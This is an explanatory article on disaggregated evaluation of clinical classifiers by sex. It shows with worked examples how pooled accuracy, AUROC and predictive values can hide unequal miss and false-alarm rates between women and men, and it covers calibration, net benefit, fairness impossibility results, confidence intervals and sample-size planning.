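# Evaluating classifiers separately for women and men: what pooled accuracy hides and how to report the results

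## What can one accuracy figure hide about women and men?

Stratified evaluation means computing a classifier's performance separately for each group of people it will serve, such as women and men. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call this disaggregated evaluation and note a similar practice in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate reporting of clinical trial results by race, gender and age. A pooled result instead gives one figure for everyone in the test.

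A pooled result is quick to read and, because it draws on more people, varies less by chance than a result for either sex alone. But it can differ greatly from the result for one sex. The simplest measure to pool is accuracy, the share of people the classifier gets right, and it can mislead even when it is reported separately for women and men.

### From a score to a table of errors

A classifier is a procedure for assigning people or things to classes, now usually a program that has learned from past cases. Clinical classifiers are mostly used to tell whether a patient has a disease or will develop it. The program takes in age, blood values, an image or a heart trace and produces a score, often a probability between 0 and 1. A clinician cannot act on a score of 0.37 alone, so someone chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags everyone who scores above it. A flag should lead to a step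 such as a referral, a further test or a treatment. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who are ill but also flags more of those who are not. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that choosing the threshold is a medical decision, and that looking for the one that maximises some statistic has little to do with how clinicians work.

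Developers fit a classifier to data from one set of people, the training data. An evaluator then runs it on other people, the test set, and compares its flags with a more reliable source, such as a biopsy, an angiogram or a later diagnosis. The test set needs different people because a classifier can learn quirks of its training patients along with the signs of disease, which makes its results on those patients look too good. For that reason, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, base any estimate of accuracy on data the classifier has not seen.

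The comparison yields four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix:

- true positives: people who have the condition and whom the classifier flags;
- false negatives: people who have the condition and whom it does not flag (misses);
- false positives: people without the condition whom it flags (false alarms);
- true negatives: people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged.

All the basic rates are fractions of these counts. They differ mainly in the denominator, that is, in whom they are about.

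| Figure | Computation | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | people with the condition ÷ everyone | base rate |
| Accuracy | (true positives + true negatives) ÷ everyone | |
| Sensitivity | true positives ÷ people with the condition | recall, true positive rate |
| Miss rate | false negatives ÷ people with the condition | false negative rate (FNR) |
| Specificity | true negatives ÷ people without the condition | true negative rate |
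| False alarm rate | false positives ÷ people without the condition | false positive rate (FPR) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ flagged people | precision |

Sensitivity and the miss rate add up to 100%, as do specificity and the false alarm rate, so if a paper reports one rate in a pair, readers can calculate the other.

Each of these figures is an estimate. A second thousand patients from the same clinics would produce slightly different counts, and so a slightly different miss rate. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about differences between groups that auditors estimate from limited samples. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. A small denominator widens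 the interval, and the denominator of the miss rate for women includes only those who are ill, who may be a small share of the women in a test set.

### Which "women" and which "men"

*Sex and Gender Equity in Research* (2016), the article behind the SAGER reporting guidelines, defines sex as a set of biological attributes, including chromosomes, hormone function and reproductive anatomy, and gender as socially constructed roles, behaviours and identities. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes between sex assigned at birth, legally recognised sex and the biological characteristics themselves.

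A clinical data set seldom holds all of this. It typically has one column with two values, copied from a health record, and the column may record any of several things. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) notes that health records can have separate fields for legal or administrative sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity, and that hospitals fill them in unevenly. Outside medicine, the label may come from an official document, the person, or an observer's guess from a photograph.

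Here, "sex" means the category recorded in medical data, however it was determined, and "women" and "men" mean the people recorded in each category. "Gender" refers to identity, self-description or perceived gender, depending on what the source measured.

### An average weighted by group size

Suppose that a test set contains 800 men and 200 women, and that the classifier is right about 90% of the men and 70% of the women. It is then right about 720 men and 140 women, or 860 people out of 1,000, and the pooled accuracy is 86%. The general rule is a weighted average:

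pooled accuracy = (share of men × accuracy in men) + (share of women × accuracy in women)

If men make up 80% of the test set and a classifier is correct for 90% of men and 70% of women, its pooled accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. That is four points below the figure for men and sixteen above the figure for women. Each point of accuracy lost among women lowers the pooled figure by only a fifth of a point, so a revision that gained two points for men and lost seven for women would still raise pooled accuracy by 0.2 points.

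A reader also can't work out the accuracy for women from the pooled figure. If pooled accuracy is 86% on a test set of 800 men and 200 women, accuracy for women could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. It is 30% if the classifier was right about every man, because it was then right about only 60 of the women. If it was right about every woman, accuracy for men was 82.5%. In an extreme example from Barocas and colleagues, a system is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, and its pooled accuracy is still 90%.

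The pooled figure also depends on the proportions of women and men in the test set. The classifier with 90% accuracy in men and 70% in women would score 80% on 500 men and 500 women, but 74% in a clinic where four patients in five are women. A hospital with mostly female patients that bought it because of the 86% figure would get lower accuracy than it expected.

### Equal accuracy, unequal misses

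Reporting accuracy separately for each sex solves that problem but leaves another. This invented example again has 800 men and 200 women, this time with a prevalence of 30% in both groups, so 240 of the men and 60 of the women are ill. The classifier's results are as follows.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Ill and found | 216 | 42 | 258 |
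| Ill and missed | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| False alarms | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| Correctly cleared | 504 | 138 | 642 |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Miss rate** | **10%** | **30%** | **14%** |
| **False alarm rate** | **10%** | **1.4%** | **8.3%** |

Accuracy is 90% for the whole test set, for the men and for the women, yet the classifier misses one ill man in ten and three ill women in ten. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would not see this difference. The women's miss rate is based on only 60 women, so its interval is wide. The sex gap, the figure for men minus the figure for women, is zero for accuracy and −20 percentage points for the miss rate. The pooled miss rate of 14% also does little to reveal the difference. Like pooled accuracy, it is a weighted average, but its weights are the numbers of ill people, and four-fifths of the ill people are men.

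The classifier is equally accurate for women and men because it makes more misses but fewer false alarms among women. At the men's error rates, it would have made 6 misses and 14 false alarms among the 200 women. It made 18 misses and 2 false alarms instead, which is also 20 errors.

Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, derive the formula behind this. The people whom a test gets right are the ill people it flags plus the healthy people it clears. As shares of everyone tested, these are sensitivity times prevalence and specificity times the remainder:

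accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

For the men this is 0.90 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.7, and for the women 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.986 × 0.7. Both come to 0.90. Accuracy averages a classifier's performance on the two classes, so even separate accuracy figures for women and men can hide differences like this one.

The rarer a condition is, the less a classifier's accuracy limits its miss rate. With 90% accuracy, ten people in every hundred are wrongly classified. At 30% prevalence, thirty in every hundred are ill, so the miss rate could be anything from zero (all ten errors are false alarms) to a third (all ten are misses). The women in the example are close to the upper end. At 10% prevalence, the miss rate could be anything from zero to 100%, because a classifier that never flagged anyone would miss all ten ill people and still be 90% accurate.

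Accuracy can also differ between the sexes when the error rates do not. Grunau and Linn give the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken under exertion, which has a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91% for coronary disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy is 89% when 5% of patients have the disease and 63% when 90% do. If a heart condition were much more common among the men in a test set than among the women, a test like this would look less accurate in men even if it missed the same share of cases in both sexes. Comparing accuracies therefore cannot establish whether women and men have the same error rates.

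Researchers who study fairness in classification already know that groups can have equal accuracy but different kinds of error, and several have built examples to show it. In a hiring example from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), the program is right about five of eight women and five of eight men, but all its errors among the women are false negatives and all its errors among the men are false positives. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, imagine a triage system with 85% accuracy in every group, where every error in one group marks a routine case as urgent and every error in another marks an emergency as routine. Berk and colleagues report that equality of overall accuracy is not a common criterion of fairness because it does not separate the two kinds of error. Opposite errors also occur in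 real models. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), the group with fewer false positives in such models also had more missed findings.

### What each error means for a patient

A miss occurs when a classifier fails to flag an ill person. *Beyond accuracy* (Habibzadeh, 2026) lists the possible consequences as delayed diagnosis, postponed treatment, a worse prognosis and, if the disease is infectious, transmission to other people. A false alarm can bring anxiety, unnecessary investigations and treatment, a diagnostic label and extra cost. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour, where a false alarm can mean the larger operation for a benign growth. However, a false alarm usually brings the patient to a clinician who may discover the mistake, whereas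 a miss is more likely to end the investigation.

Van Calster and colleagues observe that in medicine the two errors almost never do equal harm, and that a missed case is typically worse. Any threshold on a predicted probability implies a judgment about how much worse. For the ovarian model, a common recommendation is 10%, which treats the benefit of the right operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one, and so accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range of thresholds between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to between nineteen and one and a half unnecessary operations per cancer treated.

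Weights like these change how the women and men compare among the 1,000 patients. Per hundred people tested, the men have 3 misses and 7 false alarms, and the women have 9 misses and 1 false alarm. (These are shares of everyone tested. Habibzadeh calls such shares the "false negative rate" and "false positive rate", so the women's "false negative rate" would be 9%, where the usual definition gives 30%.) If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the errors add up to 34 units of harm per hundred men and 82 per hundred women. With the lowest weight in the clinicians' range, 1.5, the totals are 11.5 and 14.5. The totals are equal only when a miss and a false alarm count the same, as they do in accuracy.

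The nine-to-one weight applies to ovarian surgery, and another condition would need its own. If the illness is mild and the follow-up is dangerous, a false alarm could do more harm than a miss. The classifier would then work worse for men, who have seven false alarms per hundred, compared with one for women.

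## Which figures should be computed for each sex?

An evaluator can compute dozens of figures from a classifier's scores and the patients' diagnoses. A gap between women and men may appear in one figure but not in another, so whether anyone notices it can depend on which figures are computed. Most figures describe the errors at a threshold, how the scores rank patients, how closely predicted risk matches observed risk, or the balance of benefit and harm.

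### Error rates and predictive values

A report should give both sensitivity and specificity for each sex, because a classifier that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%. Both should be calculated at the threshold the clinic uses. A threshold chosen afterwards to suit the test data gives error rates for a classifier the clinic won't use.

Neither figure helps a clinician interpret a flag, because both require already knowing whether the patient is ill, which is what the clinician wants to find out. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not. Van Calster and colleagues consider PPV and NPV more relevant in the clinic because they start from the classifier's result, which the clinician has.

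Among the 1,000 invented patients, the classifier flagged 272 men, of whom 216 were ill, and 44 women, of whom 42 were ill. The PPV is 79% for men and 95% for women. The NPV is 95% for men and 88% for women. A flag is therefore more reliable for women than for men, but a negative result is less reliable. About one in nine of the women the classifier cleared were ill, compared with one in 22 of the men.

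Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. A classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 79% where 30% of people are ill, 69% where 20% are, and 50% where 10% are. If a disease is rarer in women, the PPV for women will be lower even when the error rates are the same for both sexes. An evaluator who finds a gap in PPV should check the prevalence in each sex before attributing the gap to the classifier.

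### Differences and ratios

The miss rates in that example, 10% for men and 30% for women, differ by 20 percentage points, or by a factor of three. The corresponding sensitivities, 90% and 70%, also differ by 20 points, but their ratio is only about 1.3. Someone could therefore make the same gap look large by reporting the ratio of miss rates, or small by reporting the ratio of sensitivities.

Ratios also don't show how large a gap is. Miss rates of 1% and 3% have the same ratio as 10% and 30%, but the first gap is 2 extra misses per hundred ill women and the second is 20. Ratios are also unstable when one rate is close to zero. The classifier raised 2 false alarms among 140 healthy women, and the men's false alarm rate is seven times as high. One more false alarm among the women would cut that ratio to 4.7, but would reduce the difference only from 8.6 percentage points to 7.9.

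Even so, ratios are common in public argument. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. A reader can't tell from "twice" how many people that is. Readers can work out everything else from the two rates and their difference in points, so those should come first, and a ratio is optional.

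### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

Papers on clinical classifiers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) first. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every case scores higher than every non-case.

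The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the probabilities from their ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. So a separate AUROC for each sex can miss a shift in one sex's scores.

Suppose healthy men's scores are normally distributed around 0 and ill men's around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Women's scores have the same spread but average half a point lower among both the healthy and the ill, perhaps because the disease raises a blood marker from a lower starting level in women. The clinic flags everyone who scores above 1.

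| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average score, ill | 2 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 1 | 84% | 69% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 1 | 84% | 93% |

In each sex, the difference between a random ill person's score and a random healthy person's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC, which is the chance that the ill person scores higher, is 92% for both sexes. The half-point shift in women's scores does not affect it, because the AUROC for women compares ill women only with healthy women. But the threshold is the same for both sexes, so the classifier misses 31% of ill women and 16% of ill men.

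Some researchers compare the whole curves instead of the areas under them. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, studies ABROCA, the area between two groups' curves, which can reveal differences that cancel out when an evaluator compares only the total areas. ABROCA would not help here because the women's and men's curves are identical, so the area between them is zero. The sexes differ in where a threshold of 1 falls on the curve, which the curve does not show.

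### Ranking women against men

A clinic that uses one waiting list or one threshold for everyone compares women with men. For such comparisons, *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposes a cross-group version of the AUROC called the xAUC, which is the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random non-case from the other. In the example above, an ill man outscores a healthy woman 96% of the time, but an ill woman outscores a healthy man only 86% of the time. The pooled AUROC combines all four pairings of ill and healthy patients by sex. If women and men were equally numerous among both the ill and the healthy, it would be 0.915, close to the 0.92 within each sex.

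Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in real data. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of a sample of 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study to predict coronary heart disease within ten years, and tested it on the other 30%. The AUROC was 0.768 in both sexes. But a man who developed the disease ranked above a woman who did not 79.5% of the time (standard error 1.3 points), while a woman who developed it ranked above a man who did not 73.7% of the time (standard error 2.0 points).

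A cross-group gap is not necessarily a fault. If men are at higher risk, accurate scores will place many healthy men above healthy women, and some above women who later fall ill. Kallus and Zhou warn that when prevalence differs, calling such a gap unjust assumes that both groups should face similar risks of misranking. They are also unsure whether anyone should adjust scores to remove the gap.

The number of pairings grows quickly with the number of groups, and three groups already give nine figures. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (JMIR AI, August 2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed one figure per group instead. Their group-level AUROC covers every pair of a case and a non-case in which at least one person belongs to the group. They did the same for the concordance index, which is the probability that, of two patients,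 the one who had the event earlier also had the higher predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues applied both to PREVENT, a recent set of equations that predict ten-year cardiovascular risk. The test set held the health records of 166,088 people in the United States, of whom 55% were female and 1.8% developed disease from fatty deposits in the arteries. The researchers compared patients by insurance, ethnicity and race, but not by sex.

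| Group | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

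Gaps widened when patients were compared across groups. Patients with private insurance had a within-group concordance of 0.787 and a group-level concordance of 0.816, and their lead over patients with public insurance grew from 0.104 to 0.186. By group-level concordance, PREVENT ranks Hispanic and Asian patients more accurately than other racial and ethnic groups, but by group-level AUROC it ranks them less accurately. Wang and colleagues call the patterns "related but not identical" and do not explain the reversal. They also say that they have not yet worked out the statistical properties of the new measures, and that estimates for small groups are highly uncertain.

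The group-level figure is also weak for comparing two sexes because every pair of a woman and a man counts towards both the women's figure and the men's. In the invented example, with equal numbers in all four categories, the group-level AUROC would be 0.913 for both sexes, which hides that the classifier ranks ill women too low. The two cross-group figures, 0.96 and 0.86, show this. With two groups there are only four figures to report, so there is little reason to condense them.

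### Calibration

When clinicians act on the probability itself, a classifier needs good calibration as well as good ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, of the women with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to be ill.

The usual check is a calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and a curve above it means the model underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve to one drawn from five or ten groups of patients, because the grouped curve depends on how the analyst forms the groups. They suggest separate curves for subgroups as one way to check a model's fairness.

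The calibration intercept and slope measure the most common departures from good calibration. An intercept above zero means that predictions are too low on average, and one below zero means that they are too high. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. The ratio of observed to expected cases is a simpler alternative to the intercept. For the ovarian tumour model, this ratio was 1.23 in a validation study of 894 women, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

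In the example with shifted scores, calibration shows a problem that does not appear in the AUROC. Suppose that 10% of each sex is ill and that a developer converts scores into probabilities using data from men. A score of 1 is halfway between the averages for healthy and ill men, so a man with that score still has a 10% risk. The same score is much closer to the average for ill women than for healthy women, so it multiplies a woman's odds by 2.7, from 1:9 to 2.7:9, which is a risk of 23%. A clinic that meant to refer anyone whose risk reached 10% would refer women only when their risk reached 23%. The women's calibration slope would be 1, which is ideal, but their intercept would be 1 instead of 0.

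Differences of this kind can appear for one characteristic and not another. Chouldechova cites early findings that a risk tool used by the US federal courts was calibrated with respect to race but not gender.

A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. A program that gave every woman the average risk for women would be calibrated, but it would not distinguish women at higher risk from women at lower risk.

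The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. The score depends on prevalence, which complicates comparisons between women and men. A model that gave everyone the prevalence p would score p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 at a prevalence of 30% and 0.09 at 10%. In the Framingham data, the score was 0.166 for women and 0.201 for men despite the identical AUROC. Coronary disease is generally less common in women, and that alone would lower their score. A scaled version divides the score by p × (1 − p) and subtracts the result from 1, which makes a comparison between the sexes somewhat fairer.

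### Net benefit

None of these measures takes account of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Net benefit does. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after giving them a smaller weight, which comes from the threshold t:

net benefit = true positives ÷ everyone − (false positives ÷ everyone) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm has a weight of one-ninth, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one ill person. The evaluator then compares the classifier with flagging everyone and with flagging no one, and the clinic is better off without the classifier if it does not beat both.

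Suppose that the threshold for the 1,000 patients was a predicted risk of 10%.

| Net benefit | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the classifier | 0.262 | 0.209 | 0.252 |
| Flagging everyone | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Flagging no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both the pooled result and the result for men favour using the classifier. For women, the clinic would do better to ignore it and send everyone for the next test, because the classifier underestimated the risk of the women it didn't flag. They all had a predicted risk below 10%, but the predictive values show that 11.5% of them were ill. Van Calster and colleagues note that poor calibration at the threshold can make a model harmful in this way.

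Net benefit is useful for comparing strategies within one sex. It can't exceed the prevalence, so if a disease is rarer in women, even a perfect classifier will have a lower net benefit in women than in men. Dividing by the prevalence gives a standardised net benefit with a maximum of 1. Some decision scientists object that this discards useful information, since a model does more good where more people are ill.

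Net benefit also depends on a weight chosen by whoever sets the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting a decision curve, which shows net benefit across the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. That range may differ between women and men if the treatment is riskier for one sex.

### Which measures the guidance recommends

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, December 2025) assesses 32 measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that no wrong set of probabilities scores better on average than the correct set. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the harms of errors correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and fourteen meet one. The F1 score, an average of PPV and sensitivity that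 is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

| Advice | Measures |
|---|---|
| Essential | AUROC; calibration plot; a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, with a decision curve; a plot of predicted risks for ill and healthy people separately |
| Optional | sensitivity with specificity; PPV with NPV; calibration intercept and slope; Brier score |
| Inadvisable | accuracy; balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity); F1; area under the precision–recall curve |

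Accuracy is not a proper measure, so it can favour a model with the wrong probabilities, as it did with the ovarian tumour model. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's underestimated risks, which improved its calibration and left its ranking unchanged. Accuracy at the 10% threshold then fell from 79% to 69%, because more women with benign tumours were now above the threshold. Net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444.

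F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve have another defect for comparing women and men, because both vary with prevalence. Even when the miss and false alarm rates are 10% in both sexes, F1 is 0.84 for a sex with a prevalence of 30% and 0.78 for one with a prevalence of 20%.

A study of sex differences should give sensitivity and specificity more weight than the guidance does. Van Calster and colleagues describe them as largely theoretical, because they start from an outcome that nobody knows at the time of prediction. That objection is fair for a clinician interpreting a result or a developer choosing between models. But an evaluator who wants to know what share of ill women a clinic sends home needs the miss rate, and none of the four essential items gives it directly. The guidance allows sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures, but it is worth making them compulsory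 when comparing women and men. The plot of predicted risks also deserves more use, because drawing it for each sex would make the half-point shift in the earlier example easy to see.

### Figures that cannot all be equal

When prevalence differs between the sexes, a classifier usually cannot have the same PPV, miss rate and false alarm rate for both. Chouldechova showed this with a short identity that follows from the confusion matrix.

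Let p be the prevalence in one sex. The ill people whom the classifier flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of that sex, where FNR is the miss rate. The healthy people whom it flags make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false alarm rate. Among flagged people, the ratio of healthy to ill is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR ÷ [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

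If PPV and the miss rate are the same for women and men but prevalence is not, the false alarm rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 80% and the miss rate 10% in both sexes, while prevalence is 30% in men and 20% in women. Of 1,000 women, 200 are ill and the classifier finds 180 of them. For PPV to be 80%, it must also flag 45 of the 800 healthy women, or 5.6%. The same calculation for men gives 9.6%. A better algorithm could close this gap while keeping PPV and the miss rate equal between the sexes only if it raised no false alarms at all.

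This arithmetic was behind the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica correctly pointed out that the tool's error rates differed between black and white defendants, and the company that made it correctly replied that its PPV was the same for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPV, the false positive and false negative rates could not both be equal across the groups.

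Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among ill people is the same in both groups, and the average score among healthy people is the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the predictions are perfect.

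In a calibrated group, the average score equals the prevalence, p. If ill people average x and healthy people average y, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x). Two calibrated groups with different prevalences can therefore share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means every prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions cannot all hold even approximately unless the prevalences are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to doctors' estimates as well as to an algorithm's.

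The shifted scores also illustrate this. They were badly calibrated for women when 10% of both sexes were ill. If 10% of men but 3.9% of women were ill, the same scores would be perfectly calibrated in both sexes, but the classifier would still miss 31% of ill women and 16% of ill men.

Equal prevalence does not guarantee equal error rates either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed the best possible predictor for each group under various assumptions. This predictor is always calibrated, but its sensitivity and false alarm rate generally differ between groups, even at equal prevalence if the disease presents differently in each group.

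These results do not make every gap unavoidable. In the 1,000 invented patients, prevalence was 30% in both sexes, so Chouldechova's identity accounts for none of the difference between miss rates of 10% and 30%. Where prevalence differs, an evaluator can use the identity to calculate how large a gap it requires.

### Letting the harm decide

The figures cannot all be equal for women and men, so someone has to decide which gap matters most. That depends on what happens to patients after the classifier flags or clears them.

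In a screening programme, people who are flagged get a further test and the rest are sent home, so the miss rate for each sex should come first. A low PPV is tolerable. At 1% prevalence, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of only 8%, but it still finds nine in ten cases. The false alarm rate matters more if the further test is dangerous.

When a flag leads directly to a burdensome intervention such as a major operation, the false alarm rate and the PPV deserve at least as much attention. Chouldechova showed that, under a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence, the average extra punishment for innocent members of one group, compared with the other, is the gap in false alarm rates multiplied by the difference in sentence. By the same reasoning, a gap of 8.6 percentage points means 86 more unnecessary operations per thousand healthy men than per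 thousand healthy women.

When a treatment is scarce, women and men compete for the same places, so the cross-group ranking and the sensitivity at the cut-off should come first. Suppose that a hospital uses the shifted scores to rank 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with 100 ill people in each group, and has about 107 places. The places run out at a score of 2, when 50 of the ill men but only 31 of the ill women have one. PPV would wrongly suggest that the ranking favours women, because 85% of the women who got a place were ill, compared with 71% of the men. Women's PPV is higher because they needed to be at higher risk to reach the same score.

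## How many women and men does a reliable comparison need?

The precision of each figure depends on its denominator. In the 1,000-patient example, the denominator for sensitivity in women is only 60, the number of ill women.

The classifier found 42 of the 60 ill women, a sensitivity of 70%, and 216 of the 240 ill men, a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% confidence interval is 57.5% to 80.1% for women and 85.6% to 93.2% for men. The gap between the sexes is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 33 points. These data are hard to reconcile with equal sensitivity, but they don't show whether the gap is modest or large.

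Testing more men would hardly help. With the same 60 ill women and an unlimited number of ill men, the interval for the gap would still be 10 to 33 points. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) therefore treat the number of ill people in the smaller group as the effective sample size for a gap in sensitivity. They do this in *KAISEN*, an audit procedure they tested on synthetic patients.

A large test set can also contain very few ill women if the disease is rare. At 10% prevalence, the same 1,000 patients would include 20 ill women and 80 ill men. If the classifier found 14 of the women and 72 of the men, the sensitivities would again be 70% and 90%, but the interval for the gap would be 2 to 42 points. The false alarm rate can be estimated more precisely because it is calculated from healthy people, and most people are healthy. In the original example, the gap in false alarm rates is 8.6 points,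 with an interval of 4 to 12.

### Calculating the intervals

The Wald interval, the simplest interval for a proportion, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the proportion and n is its denominator. The method works poorly for small groups and for proportions near 0 or 1. For the women's false alarm rate, 2 out of 140, it gives −0.5% to 3.4%, which includes impossible negative rates.

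Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the share of Wald intervals that contain the true value is erratic, and that textbook advice on when the method is safe cannot be trusted. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or another called the Jeffreys interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

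half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)

For the ill women, p is 0.7 and n is 60, so the centre is 0.688 and the half-width is 0.113. The centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed 70% is, and the limits always stay between 0% and 100%. For the women's false alarm rate, the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 5.1%.

Newcombe's method combines two Wilson intervals into one for the gap. Let m and w be the sensitivities in men and women:

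lower limit = (m − w) − √((m − men's lower limit)² + (women's upper limit − w)²)

upper limit = (m − w) + √((w − women's lower limit)² + (men's upper limit − m)²)

This gives the 9 to 33 points above. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) compared methods by calculating how often each one captures the true difference. Newcombe's interval was acceptable with 40 or more people per group, while the Wald interval generally needed about 100. For a gap in sensitivity, these numbers refer to ill people of each sex.

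### Planning the number of people

An evaluator who has yet to collect data can work out in advance how many people to include. The calculation requires a target for power, which is the probability that a study detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Singh and colleagues give this formula:

people needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ ÷ share of men + V₂ ÷ share of women) ÷ (assumed gap − tolerated gap)²

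The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The shares are the proportions of men and women in the sample. V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the chosen figure in men and women, which measure how much information one person's result provides about that figure. These variances depend on how many people the figure covers.

| Figure | Whom it covers | Variance |
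|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity or miss rate | ill people | sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ prevalence |
| Specificity or false alarm rate | healthy people | specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − prevalence) |
| PPV | flagged people | PPV × (1 − PPV) ÷ share flagged |

The assumed gap should be the smallest that would matter to patients. The tolerated gap is the largest the evaluator would accept, and can be zero. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerated gap on the gap in current care. If doctors without the classifier already have a miss rate 2 percentage points higher for women than for men, an auditor might ask whether the classifier's gap is larger than that.

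Suppose that sensitivity is 85% in men and 80% in women and that the tolerated gap is zero. At 10% prevalence, V₁ is 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.275 and V₂ is 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.1 = 1.6. If the sexes are equally represented, the formula gives

7.85 × (1.275 ÷ 0.5 + 1.6 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 18,000 people

Those 18,000 include about 900 ill people of each sex. Detecting the same five-point gap in specificity would take only about 2,000 people, because 90% of them are healthy. For PPV, the study would need about 900 flagged people of each sex, or 18,000 people in all if the classifier flags one person in ten.

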